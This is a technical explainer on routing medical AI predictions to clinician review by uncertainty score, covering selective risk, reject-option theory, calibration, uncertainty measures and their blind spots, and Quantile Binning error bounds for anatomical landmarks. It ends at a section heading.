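# Routing clinical AI predictions to human review by uncertainty: error bounds for each confidence bin and their limits

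## Sorting AI outputs by uncertainty: the basic terms

Uncertainty-based referral divides work between a medical AI system and the clinicians who use it. The system analyses a scan, a slide or a patient record and returns an output, such as the label "pneumonia" or the position of a heart valve. It also returns an uncertainty score, a number that should be higher when the output is more likely to be wrong or further from the truth. Developers fix one or more thresholds in advance to divide the range of scores into bins, and each new case is assigned to a bin by its score. Accepted cases, those in the low-uncertainty bins, keep the AI output without full review. The rest, called referred cases, go to a clinician. Some designs add an intermediate option. In *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026), which concerns software that outlines structures in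 images, the system may also request a small correction when that would probably settle the case.

When a model gives a prediction without a confidence score, people usually cannot see how uncertain it was. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, describes a classifier of bone marrow cells that gives 52% to "plasma cell" and 48% to "precursor B-cell". Common practice is to report only the more probable label, although the number of plasma cells helps decide whether a patient has multiple myeloma. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argued that medical models should be able to return "I don't know" and prompt a second opinion, as physicians do with an unusual patient. They noted that four of the most cited medical models published since 2016 could not abstain.

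In a heart disease example, Kompa and colleagues refitted a simple risk model 1,000 times on resampled patient data and measured how much each patient's predicted risk varied. One patient had a mean risk of 55% with a standard deviation of 7.6 points; another had 65% with 15.3 points. The second patient's prediction depends much more on which records were in the training data, so they would seek more information about that patient before deciding. When a model abstains, the clinician can still see its output, together with the warning.

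This sorting saves work safely only if errors are concentrated in the bins referred to human review and someone can establish an upper limit, called the error bound, on the errors left in each accepted bin.

### One thousand X-rays in three bins

In an invented example, a model labels 1,000 chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not. Experts check every label and find 80 mistakes.

| Bin | Cases | Wrong labels | Error rate |
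|---|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| Middle | 250 | 20 | 8% |
| High uncertainty | 150 | 54 | 36% |
| All cases | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

If the hospital accepts only the low-uncertainty bin, its coverage (the share of all cases it accepts) is 60% and its selective risk (the error rate among accepted cases) is 1%. Clinicians read the other 400 X-rays, of which the model labelled 74 wrongly and 326 correctly. If the hospital also accepts the middle bin, clinicians read only 150 X-rays, but coverage rises to 85% and selective risk to 3.1%, or 26 errors in 850.

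Raising the threshold between the low and middle bins might move 100 cases, 4 of them wrong, into the low bin. The low bin would then hold 700 cases with 10 errors (1.4%), and the middle bin 150 cases with 16 errors (10.7%). Both error rates rise, although no output has changed, because the moved cases have a 4% error rate, which is higher than the low bin's was and lower than the middle bin's. A bin's error rate depends on the thresholds as well as the model, so a bound computed for one set of thresholds does not apply to another.

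In practice, a system can sort cases using more than one number. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five networks separately and sent an image to a radiologist for review when the networks disagreed too much. For the remaining images, the system suggested no needle biopsy if the estimated probability of cancer was low and recommended biopsy if it was high. Images with probabilities in between were also sent for review. Of 5,000 images, 8.86% received the no-biopsy suggestion, 60.00% received the biopsy recommendation and 31.14% went to review.

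Only 14 of the 3,574 malignant images, or 0.39%, ended up with the no-biopsy suggestion. But that group held just 443 images, so about 3% of its suggestions were wrong. A bound on the bin's errors has to limit the 3%. (The figure would be lower in an ordinary clinic, since 71.5% of the images in this dataset were malignant and most thyroid nodules are benign.)

### The risk-coverage curve

Varying the threshold over its full range gives a curve, with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses the usual method, computing the error rate among the most confident test cases as their number grows from one to the full set.

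For the X-rays, the curve passes through 1% risk at 60% coverage, 1.4% at 70% and 3.1% at 85%, and ends at 8% when the hospital accepts everything. It climbs gently and then steeply because the hospital accepts the least reliable outputs last. A worthless score would give a roughly flat line at 8%, since any group of cases it picked would have about the same error rate as the whole set. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the accuracy a perfect score would achieve at coverage *c*. If *a* is the accuracy over all cases, this is 1 when *c* ≤ *a* and *a*/*c* when *c* is larger. Here *a* is 0.92, so with a perfect score the hospital could accept 920 X-rays without an error. A real score is unlikely to achieve this, partly because some images are ambiguous even to an ideal reader.

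*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports one point on such a curve for brain tumour scans. Withholding the most uncertain 5% raised accuracy on the rest to 98.0%, from 96.2% with one network and 96.4% with another. At 96.2% accuracy, 1,000 scans contain 38 errors, about 19 among the 50 withheld scans and 19 among the accepted ones. Reviewing the withheld scans would therefore catch at most about half the errors.

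Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is roughly the average selective risk over all coverages. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend this area as the main metric because it reflects both the accuracy of the classifier and the quality of the score. They acknowledge that some uses call for a single point on the curve instead. A hospital that uses one fixed threshold is probably such a case.

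### Chow's reject option

The theory is much older than medical AI. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace most of it to two papers by C. K. Chow. The first, from 1957, dealt with machines that recognise printed characters. The second, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave an optimum rule for rejecting a case and a general relation between the error and rejection rates.

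Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state the rule in general form in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. Let *r*(*x*) be the expected loss from accepting the output on case *x*, and ε the loss from rejecting it. The rule accepts the output when *r*(*x*) < ε and rejects it when *r*(*x*) > ε. When the two are equal, either choice is equally good. If the loss from a referral is a tenth of the loss from a wrong label, the hospital should refer every case with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

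Few hospitals could measure a missed pneumonia and ten minutes of a radiologist's time on the same scale. Franc and colleagues analyse two formulations that avoid this comparison. One sets a target for selective risk and accepts as many cases as that allows; the other fixes the coverage and minimises selective risk. They prove that both lead to a rule like Chow's, a threshold on *r*(*x*), though the threshold's value may differ. In the X-ray example, a selective risk target of 1.5% allows a threshold that accepts 700 cases. A department with time to review only 150 cases accepts 850, with a selective risk of 3.1%.

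A target for selective risk limits only the average error rate. The 100 X-rays that crossed the threshold earlier had an error rate of 4%, but 600 safer cases kept the average under the 1.5% target. A separate bound for each bin reveals such a group if the bins are narrow enough.

### Ranking and calibration

Chow's rule requires *r*(*x*), which nobody knows for a real patient, so a computed score has to stand in for it. Ranking and calibration are two separate measures of how well the score does this. Ranking is good when riskier cases get higher uncertainty scores. Calibration is good when stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Under the definition Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues (2026) use in *UQMIA*, outputs with a stated probability of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Formally, calibration is perfect when P(output correct | stated confidence = *t*) = *t* for every *t*.

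Calibration and correct ordering can each occur without the other. Suppose the X-ray model attached a confidence of 92% to each of its 1,000 labels. It would be perfectly calibrated, because 920 of the labels are right, but the identical scores would be useless for sorting. Suppose instead that it attached 99.9% to every case in the low-uncertainty bin, 99% in the middle bin and 98% in the high-uncertainty bin. The true shares of correct labels are 99%, 92% and 64%. The bins would be in the right order, but a clinician who believed the 98% would trust a group in which more than a third of the labels are wrong.

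How well a threshold works depends on how the scores rank the cases. Jaeger and colleagues point out that one can choose a cut-off on held-out labelled cases, for instance so that at most 5% errors remain, without calibrated scores. Recalibration that changes the scores but keeps their order leaves the same cases accepted at any given coverage. In experiments on everyday photographs, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, improved calibration but hardly narrowed the gap to a score that ranks cases perfectly. Combining five separately trained networks, which does reorder the cases, narrowed it most.

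Calibration matters when someone uses the confidence score itself, as when a clinician reads "90%" on a screen or a hospital applies Chow's rule with a fixed rejection penalty.

### Wrong labels and wrong measurements

A label is either right or wrong, so an error bound for a bin of labels limits the share that are wrong. Studies often assess positive and negative labels separately. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive labels that are truly positive, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative labels that are truly negative.

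Many medical systems return measurements, so the size of their errors matters. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Heatmap-based Landmark Localization*, Schöbs, Swift and Lu (2022) sort software's predictions of anatomical points on heart and skull images into bins of rising uncertainty. For each bin, they estimate a pair of bounds on the distance between the predicted and true points. The user then decides which bins to review. When a system outlines an organ or tumour, the error is usually how far its outline falls short of full overlap with an expert's.

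Coverage and risk also apply to measurements, as in *SelectiveNet* (2019), a neural network with a built-in reject option, but risk becomes the average error. An average can hide large errors. If 99 landmarks are off by 2 mm and one by 40 mm, the average is still only 2.4 mm. A bound on measurement error must therefore specify whether it limits the average, the largest error or the share of errors above some size. The last option uses a tolerance to classify each measurement as right or wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) usually sets this tolerance at zero for labels and above zero for measurements. With a tolerance of 5 mm, errors of 6 mm and 60 mm count equally as wrong.

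With outlines, it is also unclear how much to refer for review. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) notes that referring single pixels produces fragmented maps that may be impractical to review, while referring whole images discards the good parts of an outline along with the bad.

### Estimated and guaranteed bounds

In the invented example, experts had checked every label. In daily use nobody knows which accepted outputs are wrong, so developers compute thresholds and bounds beforehand from a calibration set, which contains labelled cases not used to train the model. Jaeger and colleagues, among others, call it the validation set. A test set contains other labelled cases, used only to check whether the thresholds and bounds hold. Checking them on the calibration set would make them look better than they are, because the developers chose thresholds that did well on those cases.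 Sadib and colleagues used one set of cases to adjust the probabilities and another to choose the thresholds, and kept the test images separate from both.

An estimated bound is a limit fitted to the calibration set with no stated probability of holding. Suppose the 1,000 X-rays are the calibration set, and a developer announces a limit of 1% for the low-uncertainty bin because 6 of its 600 labels were wrong. Even if the true long-run rate is exactly 1%, the next 600 such cases will usually contain 2 to 10 errors, and the true rate may well be higher. A guaranteed bound adds a margin for this sampling uncertainty. For 6 errors in 600, the standard binomial calculation gives an upper limit of just under 2% at 95% confidence, provided nobody used the same cases to pick the threshold.

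*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) puts the idea into a form that many later papers use. The user chooses a target risk *r\** and a small number δ, and the method looks for a threshold such that P(selective risk > *r\**) < δ. The probability is over random draws of the calibration set. With δ at 5%, fewer than one calibration set in twenty would lead to a threshold whose selective risk exceeds the target, but a hospital cannot tell whether its own set is one of these.

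These guarantees generally assume that calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe as every ordering of the cases being equally probable. This is a slightly weaker condition than independent draws from one population. A new scanner or a sicker group of patients can break this assumption. Any such difference between the calibration cases and those met in use is called a distribution shift. Jaeger and colleagues set thresholds meant to keep errors at or below 15% on a collection of photographs. The limit held on new photographs of the same kind but began to fail when the researchers corrupted the images.

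Even under exchangeability, a guarantee about a bin is not a guarantee about each patient in it. Kompa and colleagues compare this to the difference between the average five-year survival rate for a cancer and the rate predicted for a particular person. They note that methods that assume nothing about the distribution of the data cannot, in general, provide guarantees for individual patients.

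## Uncertainty scores and the errors they miss

The uncertainty score determines which errors end up among the accepted cases. Developers can choose from several scores, which differ in how much computation they need and which errors they miss.

### Scores from one prediction

Most classifiers return a probability for each possible label. The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the highest of them:

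*u*(*x*) = 1 − max *p*(*c* | *x*), with the maximum over all labels *c*.

An X-ray with 90% for pneumonia and 10% for no pneumonia gets a score of 0.10. Entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the highest:

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*), summed over all labels *c*.

Entropy is zero when one label has a probability of 1 and greatest when all labels are equally probable. With natural logarithms, the X-ray above has an entropy of 0.325, and an X-ray with both labels at 50% has an entropy of 0.693, the maximum for two labels.

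With two labels, the highest probability and the entropy rank cases by uncertainty in the same order, so a hospital can sort by either. With three labels, the order can differ. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have the same highest value as 50%, 25% and 25%, but the first set has an entropy of 0.69 and the second 1.04.

Both scores are calculated from a single network's predicted probabilities, so they need almost no extra computation. But those probabilities can be high even for an image unlike anything in the training data.

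### Scores from repeated predictions

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on when the network is in use. The software runs the same image through the network *T* times, with different parts switched off each time, and averages the probabilities. The uncertainty score is often their standard deviation:

*s*(*x*) = √[(1/*T*) Σ (*p*ₜ − *p̄*)²], where *p*ₜ is the probability from run *t* and *p̄* is the average.

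Test-time augmentation runs the same network on altered copies of the image, such as flipped or slightly rotated ones. An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks, and its score reflects how much they disagree.

Entropy can split the result of any such set of *N* predictions into two parts:

*H*(*p̄*) = (1/*N*) Σ *H*(*p*ₙ) + disagreement.

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The remaining term is their disagreement, which is called mutual information.

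Suppose four networks assess two X-rays. All four give the first X-ray a 50% probability of pneumonia. For the second, two give 99% and two give 1%. The average is 50% for both X-rays, so both have a total entropy of 0.693. For the first X-ray, each network's own entropy is also 0.693 and the disagreement is zero. For the second, each network's entropy is only 0.056 and the disagreement is 0.637. A hospital that sorted by disagreement alone would accept the prediction for the first X-ray without review, even though none of the networks could classify it.

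This may help to explain a result from Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, who compared scores on more than 242,000 photographs of the retina. They tested three diseases with three models each. In all nine combinations, the standard deviation within a five-member ensemble ranked errors worse than the highest class probability did. The members also shared one fixed image-processing network and differed only in a small final layer, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. (The five networks that helped most in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments did not have this handicap.)

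Test-time augmentation did well on some of the retinal tasks. With one general-purpose network, it allowed 60.8% coverage for glaucoma at a selective risk of 5%, compared with 43.7% for the highest class probability and 17.5% for the ensemble's standard deviation. For diabetic retinopathy, it was worse than the highest class probability at ranking errors, and no score allowed more than 6.0% coverage at 5% risk. Developers therefore have to compare scores on their own task.

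### Distance from the training data

A distance score measures how unusual a case is. The network first converts the input into a list of numbers, *f*(*x*). The developer groups the training cases of each class into clusters and records their centres, *μ*ₖ. The score for a new case is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre of the predicted class:

*d*(*x*) = min √[(*f*(*x*) − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*ₖ)], with the minimum over that class's centres.

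Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the training cases vary around their centres. Dividing by it gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training cases vary little.

*Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* argues for such scores because standard Bayesian networks do not guarantee that their scores reflect how much evidence supports a prediction, whereas distance-aware methods tie the score to the training data. But a case can lie close to the training data and still be ambiguous. In *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes*, Morales-Sánchez, Montalvo and Martínez (2026) looked for patients whose notes suggested possible HIV infection. They referred a patient if the distance exceeded the 99th percentile among correctly classified calibration cases.

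The distance rule alone accepted 98.8% of patients. Among them, the F2 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV but gives more weight to sensitivity, was 0.831. A check for ambiguous predictions accepted 92.6% with an F2 of 0.902, and both checks together accepted 91.3% with an F2 of 0.913. Most of the improvement in F2 came from the ambiguity check, and the confidence intervals for 0.902 and 0.913 overlap. The distance rule did identify some unusual cases, including notes in which psychiatric terms drove the prediction although they had hardly mattered in the calibration notes.

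Some tasks allow more specialised scores, such as those that landmark software computes from its heatmaps.

### Confidence from language models

There are three ways to get an uncertainty score from a language model that answers medical questions. The first is to prompt the model to state its confidence, say from 1 to 10, after its answer. The second is to sample several answers to the same question and measure how often they agree, or average the confidence stated in each. The third is to use the probabilities of the tokens, the words and word fragments that make up an answer.

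Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, give a formula for the token method when the possible answers are known. Let *S*ₖ be the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in answer *k*, each given the image, the question and the tokens before it. Then

*P*(answer *k*) = exp(*S*ₖ) / Σ exp(*S*ⱼ), with the sum over all possible answers *j*.

On image classification, the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.26 for this reconstructed probability and 0.08 for a model trained to return a distribution over the answers directly. For findings on chest X-rays, it was 0.30 and 0.01. However, on classification the trained distribution separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the reconstruction did, so it would not have made sorting easier. The classification test used only 200 images, from the same sources as the training data.

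The costs vary widely:

| Score | Computation beyond the ordinary prediction |
|---|---|
| Highest class probability or entropy | Almost none |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One pass per sample (50 in Jebeli and colleagues) |
| Test-time augmentation | One pass per altered image (20 in Jebeli and colleagues) |
| Ensemble | Training and running every member (ten models in Morales-Sánchez and colleagues) |
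| Distance from training data | Centres and covariance computed once, then a short calculation per case |
| Stated confidence | A few more tokens of output |
| Sampled confidence | One full answer per sample |
| Token probabilities | Scoring each possible answer |

### Ambiguous data and lack of knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguous data and would remain even if the model had learned the best possible rule from unlimited training cases. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* gives disconnected leads as one cause and points out that neither a better model nor a human reader can reduce this uncertainty. That holds for a human who sees only the model's input, but a doctor may also know the patient's age or history. According to *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making*, only other sources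 of data or a change in how the data are collected, such as a more reliable test, can reduce it.

Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, arises when the training data do not determine how to label a case. More training cases of the same kind would reduce it. A rare disease or images from a new hospital's scanner can cause it.

The two kinds of uncertainty may call for different responses. If an X-ray is too blurred to read, a second radiologist reading the same image will probably add little, and the patient needs a repeat X-ray or a CT scan. If the image is sharp but shows a disease that was missing from the training data, a specialist may recognise it at once. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* notes that most clinical systems nevertheless merge the two kinds into one confidence score.

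Many clinicians seem to want the system to distinguish ambiguous cases from cases outside its knowledge. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a study of AI prescribing, presented them with one scenario of each kind without naming the kinds. Of those who responded, 59.8% thought the two needed fundamentally different approaches to review, and 22.7% would have treated them alike. For the ambiguous case, 71.0% preferred a summary of the competing options and 15.3% preferred that the system give no answer. For the case outside the system's knowledge, 36.9% preferred the summary and 46.9% preferred no answer. The survey did not measure whether either display led to better decisions.

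When a further test is the right response, entropy can help to choose it. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) uses the expected reduction in uncertainty about the disease *Y* from the result *F*ⱼ of test *j*:

*I*(*Y*; *F*ⱼ) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *F*ⱼ).

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of a disease. A test with 90% sensitivity and specificity would lower the entropy from 0.693 to 0.325 on average, while a test with 70% for both would lower it only to 0.611. The more accurate test ranks higher under the formula, but a hospital would also have to weigh its cost and risk.

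Researchers often treat the average entropy of an ensemble's individual predictions as uncertainty from ambiguous data, and disagreement among its networks as uncertainty from lack of knowledge. This works only if the networks disagree on inputs that their training data covers poorly. Networks trained on the same incomplete data may all assign high probability to the same wrong answer, and then both measures are close to zero.

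### Confident errors

A confident error is a wrong prediction with a low uncertainty score. *Predicting Response to Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy in Ovarian Cancer from CT Baseline* (2026) contrasts these errors with correct but uncertain predictions. Many of the uncertain predictions were for patients close to the cut-off between responders and non-responders, where the reference label is itself debatable. Closeness to the cut-off did not fully explain the confident errors.

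Moving the threshold does little to catch errors with low uncertainty scores. In the invented X-ray example, the low-uncertainty bin contained six wrong labels. Suppose one of these errors had the 20th lowest score of the 1,000. A threshold strict enough to refer it would also refer the 980 X-rays with higher scores, and the hospital would accept only 19. Recalibration that keeps the order would leave the error in 20th place, so catching it without referring nearly every X-ray requires a score that ranks the cases differently.

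The clearest medical example is *Confidence is Not Reliability* (Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues, 2026), which used two networks to outline brain tumours in MRI scans of 126 patients and computed entropy from 20 Monte Carlo dropout passes. The most important part was the enhancing tumour, which doctors use to judge the response to chemotherapy. Dice scores measured how well the outlines overlapped with the reference outlines, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect overlap.

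| Enhancing tumour | SegResNet | UNet-Res |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice score | 0.918 | 0.714 |
| Mean entropy | 0.336 | 0.054 |

UNet-Res drew the worse outlines but had much lower entropy, which stayed near zero however large the error was. Patients whose outlines fell more than 40% short of full overlap had about the same entropy as patients with good outlines.

The problem did not show up in a common summary measure, the AUROC for error detection, which was 0.977 for SegResNet and 0.975 for UNet-Res. This AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. The vast majority of voxels in a scan are easy background, so a wrong voxel needs only a little entropy to rank above nearly all the correct ones. The AUROC over the whole scan can therefore be high even when the scores are useless inside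 the tumour.

Wong and colleagues also report a calibration error of 0.915 for UNet-Res on the enhancing tumour. This figure probably overstates the error, because the calculation included voxels with a predicted probability below 0.1 only if they were tumour. The miscalibration is clearer between predicted probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, where about 40% of voxels were enhancing tumour whatever the prediction.

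Monte Carlo dropout did give a useful score for SegResNet. The quarter of patients with the highest entropy had a median Dice score of 0.835 for the whole tumour, compared with 0.925 in the lowest quarter. The theory behind the method fits UNet-Res better, because only that network was trained with dropout. A developer could not have predicted from the method alone which network's scores would fail.

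The kind of error that uncertainty scores miss also varies by task. In whole-body cancer scans, *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models* (2026) found that false alarms had the highest uncertainty and that missed tumour tissue was harder to detect from the score. In retinal images, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* found raised uncertainty around thin vessels that the model missed. The model's confident errors were bright artefacts that it mistook for vessels, and neither dropout nor test-time augmentation reliably caught them.

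### When confidence stays high on harder questions

In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) found the same failure in MedGemma, Google's open medical model for images and text. They asked a small version, with 4 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions about medical images from three collections of increasing difficulty. Its accuracy fell from 70.5% to 45.5% and then to 23.8%, roughly what guessing among four options would achieve, but its stated confidence stayed high throughout. Even on the easiest collection, its confidence averaged 83% for right answers and 76% for wrong ones.

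The researchers then trained the model to state its confidence more accurately. They gave it 4,000 questions, each in four versions that combined either the original image or a black one with either the original answer options or a reshuffled set containing new wrong options. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of correct answers became the target confidence, so seven correct answers gave a target of 70%. Training penalised the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and this target. A second penalty applied when confidence and accuracy changed by different amounts between versions, so that removing the image would lower confidence only as much as it lowered accuracy.

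On new questions from the collection used for training, a threshold of 3 out of 10 flagged 10.6% of cases for review. Of the flagged answers, 91.5% were wrong, which accounted for 49.8% of all errors. At the same threshold, the untrained model flagged 0.1% of cases and caught almost no errors. SteerConf, a method that samples answers under differently worded instructions, flagged 4.6% of cases and caught 9.9% of errors. The gains from training are large, but about half the errors still passed without review. Accuracy after training was 80.5%, so the selective risk, or the share of unflagged answers that were wrong, was about 11%.

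The gains shrank on unfamiliar material. On the hardest collection, every method ranked right answers above wrong ones about as often as chance would, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.51 for MedGemma. When the model made a recommendation only at a confidence of 6 or more, training still cut wrong recommendations from 76 to 25 per 100 questions, because it lowered the model's confidence across the whole collection. A hospital could treat such low confidence as a warning that a set of cases is too hard for the model, but could not use the scores to choose which of those cases to accept.

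### Adding a second score

In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) added a second score to the ordinary confidence score. Their classifier was trained on 137,593 chest X-rays to detect eight findings. For each finding, they computed the standard deviation over 30 Monte Carlo dropout passes and used logistic regression to combine it with the classifier's confidence. The AUROC for error detection rose from 0.74 to 0.77, so the second score added a little information.

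They also tested a medical agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, that had to accept each finding or order a further check, such as a second reading by a radiologist. The agent received either the raw confidence and standard deviation or a flag, based on the same two numbers, that marked the finding as "elevated risk" or "normal". It caught 63% of the classifier's errors with the raw numbers and 79% with the flag. Among findings with above-median uncertainty, the share in which the agent accepted a wrong result fell from 8.5% to 2.7%.

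Part of that fall came from extra review, because the agent ordered checks for 84% of these uncertain findings instead of 66%. The format seems to have mattered more than the dropout score, since a flag based on confidence alone also raised the share of errors caught, by 11 percentage points. The 500 cases were simulated consultations based on one hospital's X-rays, and no clinicians took part. A newer language model might make better use of the raw numbers.

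### Learning which cases to reject

A developer can also train a separate model to predict the classifier's mistakes. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) suggests that if nothing predicts the mistakes better than the confidence score does, the score is close to the best possible ranking, so a separate model would add little.

In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues apply the idea to ensembles of three or five networks. For each image they compute the highest averaged probability, max *p̄*(*c*), and the entropy of the averaged probabilities, *H*(*p̄*). A small network learns from labelled cases outside the training set to turn these two numbers into a probability that the ensemble is wrong. The system rejects the image if that probability exceeds a threshold. They report that, across twelve collections of medical images, the method reduces the area under the risk-coverage curve by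 an average of 68.2% compared with a standard ensemble.

The method may not do as well elsewhere. The entropy of the networks' average prediction can be the same whether they disagree or are all unsure, as with the two X-rays at 50%, although Nguyen Hong and colleagues describe it as a measure of disagreement. With two labels, entropy adds no information beyond the highest probability, so the small network could improve the ranking only by learning that some more confident predictions are wrong more often than less confident ones.

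The gains at the chosen thresholds are also smaller than the areas suggest. For brain haemorrhage with five networks, the area fell from 0.0221 to 0.0043, but accuracy on accepted scans was 95.4% with the system, which rejected 7.4% of scans, and 94.8% with the standard ensemble, which rejected 4.6%. On another set of head scans, the rejection rates are all multiples of 1/30, so the test probably involved about 30 images.

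The method also cannot separate two scans for which the ensemble gives the same averaged probabilities. If every network gives the same label 99% on both scans, but that label is right for only one of them, the rejection network receives identical inputs and has to accept both or reject both.

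## Quantile Binning: estimated error bounds for measurements

Quantile Binning, which Schöbs and colleagues proposed for anatomical landmarks, uses a calibration set to estimate bounds on the errors in each bin. A score alone does not show how large these errors are, even if it ranks cases well. The method works with any continuous score and any continuous measure of error. In the experiments, often only about half of the errors in a bin fell within the estimated bounds.

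A landmark is a point, such as the tip of the left ventricle or the corner of the jaw, that a doctor marks on an image to measure or align something.

### Three scores from heatmaps

Landmark software usually produces a heatmap, in which pixels more likely to be the landmark have higher values. The pixel with the highest value, the peak, is the prediction. Schöbs and colleagues used two networks that build heatmaps differently. U-Net analyses the whole image and learns to draw a round blob centred on the landmark. PHD-Net, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters, predicts the landmark's position separately from each small patch of the image, then builds its heatmap by counting these predictions as votes.

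The simplest score, single maximum heatmap activation (S-MHA), uses the height of the peak from one network:

*u* = 1 / (max *h*(*x*) + ε), with the maximum over all pixels *x*.

Here *h*(*x*) is the heatmap's value at pixel *x*, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A tall peak gives a low uncertainty score.

Ensemble maximum heatmap activation (E-MHA) applies the same formula to the average heatmap of *T* separately trained networks. The peak of that heatmap is also the predicted point.

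Ensemble coordinate prediction variance (E-CPV) ignores the height of the peaks. It takes the peak *x*ₜ from each network, uses their average position *x̄* as the prediction, and measures how far the peaks lie from it:

*u* = (1/*T*) Σ ‖*x*ₜ − *x̄*‖.

Suppose five networks each produce a sharp peak of height 0.9, three at one point and two at another 20 mm away. The average heatmap has peaks of 0.54 at the first point and 0.36 at the second, so E-MHA predicts the first point, with a score of about 1.9. E-CPV predicts a point 8 mm from the first and 12 mm from the second, where no network placed the landmark, and gives it a score of 9.6 mm. If all five networks instead had a faint peak of 0.2 at the same pixel, E-CPV would be zero, its lowest possible value, while E-MHA would rise to 5.

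### From scores to bins and bounds

The method has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on the calibration images and record the uncertainty score and the error (the distance from the expert's mark) for each.
2. Sort the cases by score and cut the list into *Q* bins of equal size. The scores at the cuts become the thresholds. The lowest bin starts at zero and the highest has no upper limit.
3. Fit a line that predicts the error from the score and never falls as the score rises.
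4. Read the line at each threshold. The values at a bin's two edges are its lower and upper error bounds. The lowest bin gets only an upper bound and the highest only a lower one.

A new prediction goes into the bin that contains its score and is assigned that bin's error bounds. If the calibration cases resemble the new ones, each bin should receive about the same share of new cases. With five bins, a department that reviews only the highest bin can then expect to review about a fifth of its cases. In the experiments, each bin received roughly 20% of cases.

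The thresholds must come from data because the scores have no fixed meaning. Two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights can produce peaks of different typical heights. Schöbs and colleagues therefore compute new thresholds for every trained model.

The third step uses isotonic regression. If *e*ᵢ is the error of case *i* and *u*ᵢ its score, isotonic regression chooses the fitted values *f*ᵢ that minimise

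Σ (*f*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ)², subject to *f*ᵢ ≤ *f*ⱼ whenever *u*ᵢ ≤ *u*ⱼ.

The regression estimates the error at each threshold from neighbouring cases as well as the case at the threshold, because the observed error of a single case might be unusually large or small.

### Ten cases by hand

Isotonic regression is easy to do on paper. Go through the cases in order of score. Whenever an error is lower than the fitted value before it, replace both with their average, and keep averaging backwards until the values no longer fall. Here are ten invented calibration cases, with E-CPV as the score:

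| Case | Score (mm) | Error (mm) | Fitted error (mm) | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 18 | 15 | 5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 12 | 15 | 5 |

Case 3 has a smaller error than case 2, so both get the average of 5 and 3, which is 4. The same happens to cases 5 and 6, 7 and 8, and 9 and 10. With *Q* = 5, each bin holds two cases, and the threshold between two bins is the score of the first case in the higher bin. The fitted errors at the four thresholds are 4, 6, 8 and 15 mm.

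| Bin | Scores (mm) | Estimated bounds | Errors of its two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.8 | Below 4 mm | 2 and 5 mm |
| 2 | 0.8 to 1.1 | 4 to 6 mm | 3 and 5 mm |
| 3 | 1.1 to 1.6 | 6 to 8 mm | 9 and 3 mm |
| 4 | 1.6 to 2.8 | 8 to 15 mm | 10 and 6 mm |
| 5 | 2.8 and above | 15 mm or more | 18 and 12 mm |

A hospital that tolerates errors of up to 6 mm would accept the predictions in bins 1 and 2 and review those in the other three. A new image with a score of 0.7 would go into bin 1, with an estimated error below 4 mm.

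Only four of the ten errors lie within their bin's bounds, even though the bounds were calculated from these same cases. In bin 1, one of the two errors exceeds the 4 mm limit.

### Results on heart and skull images

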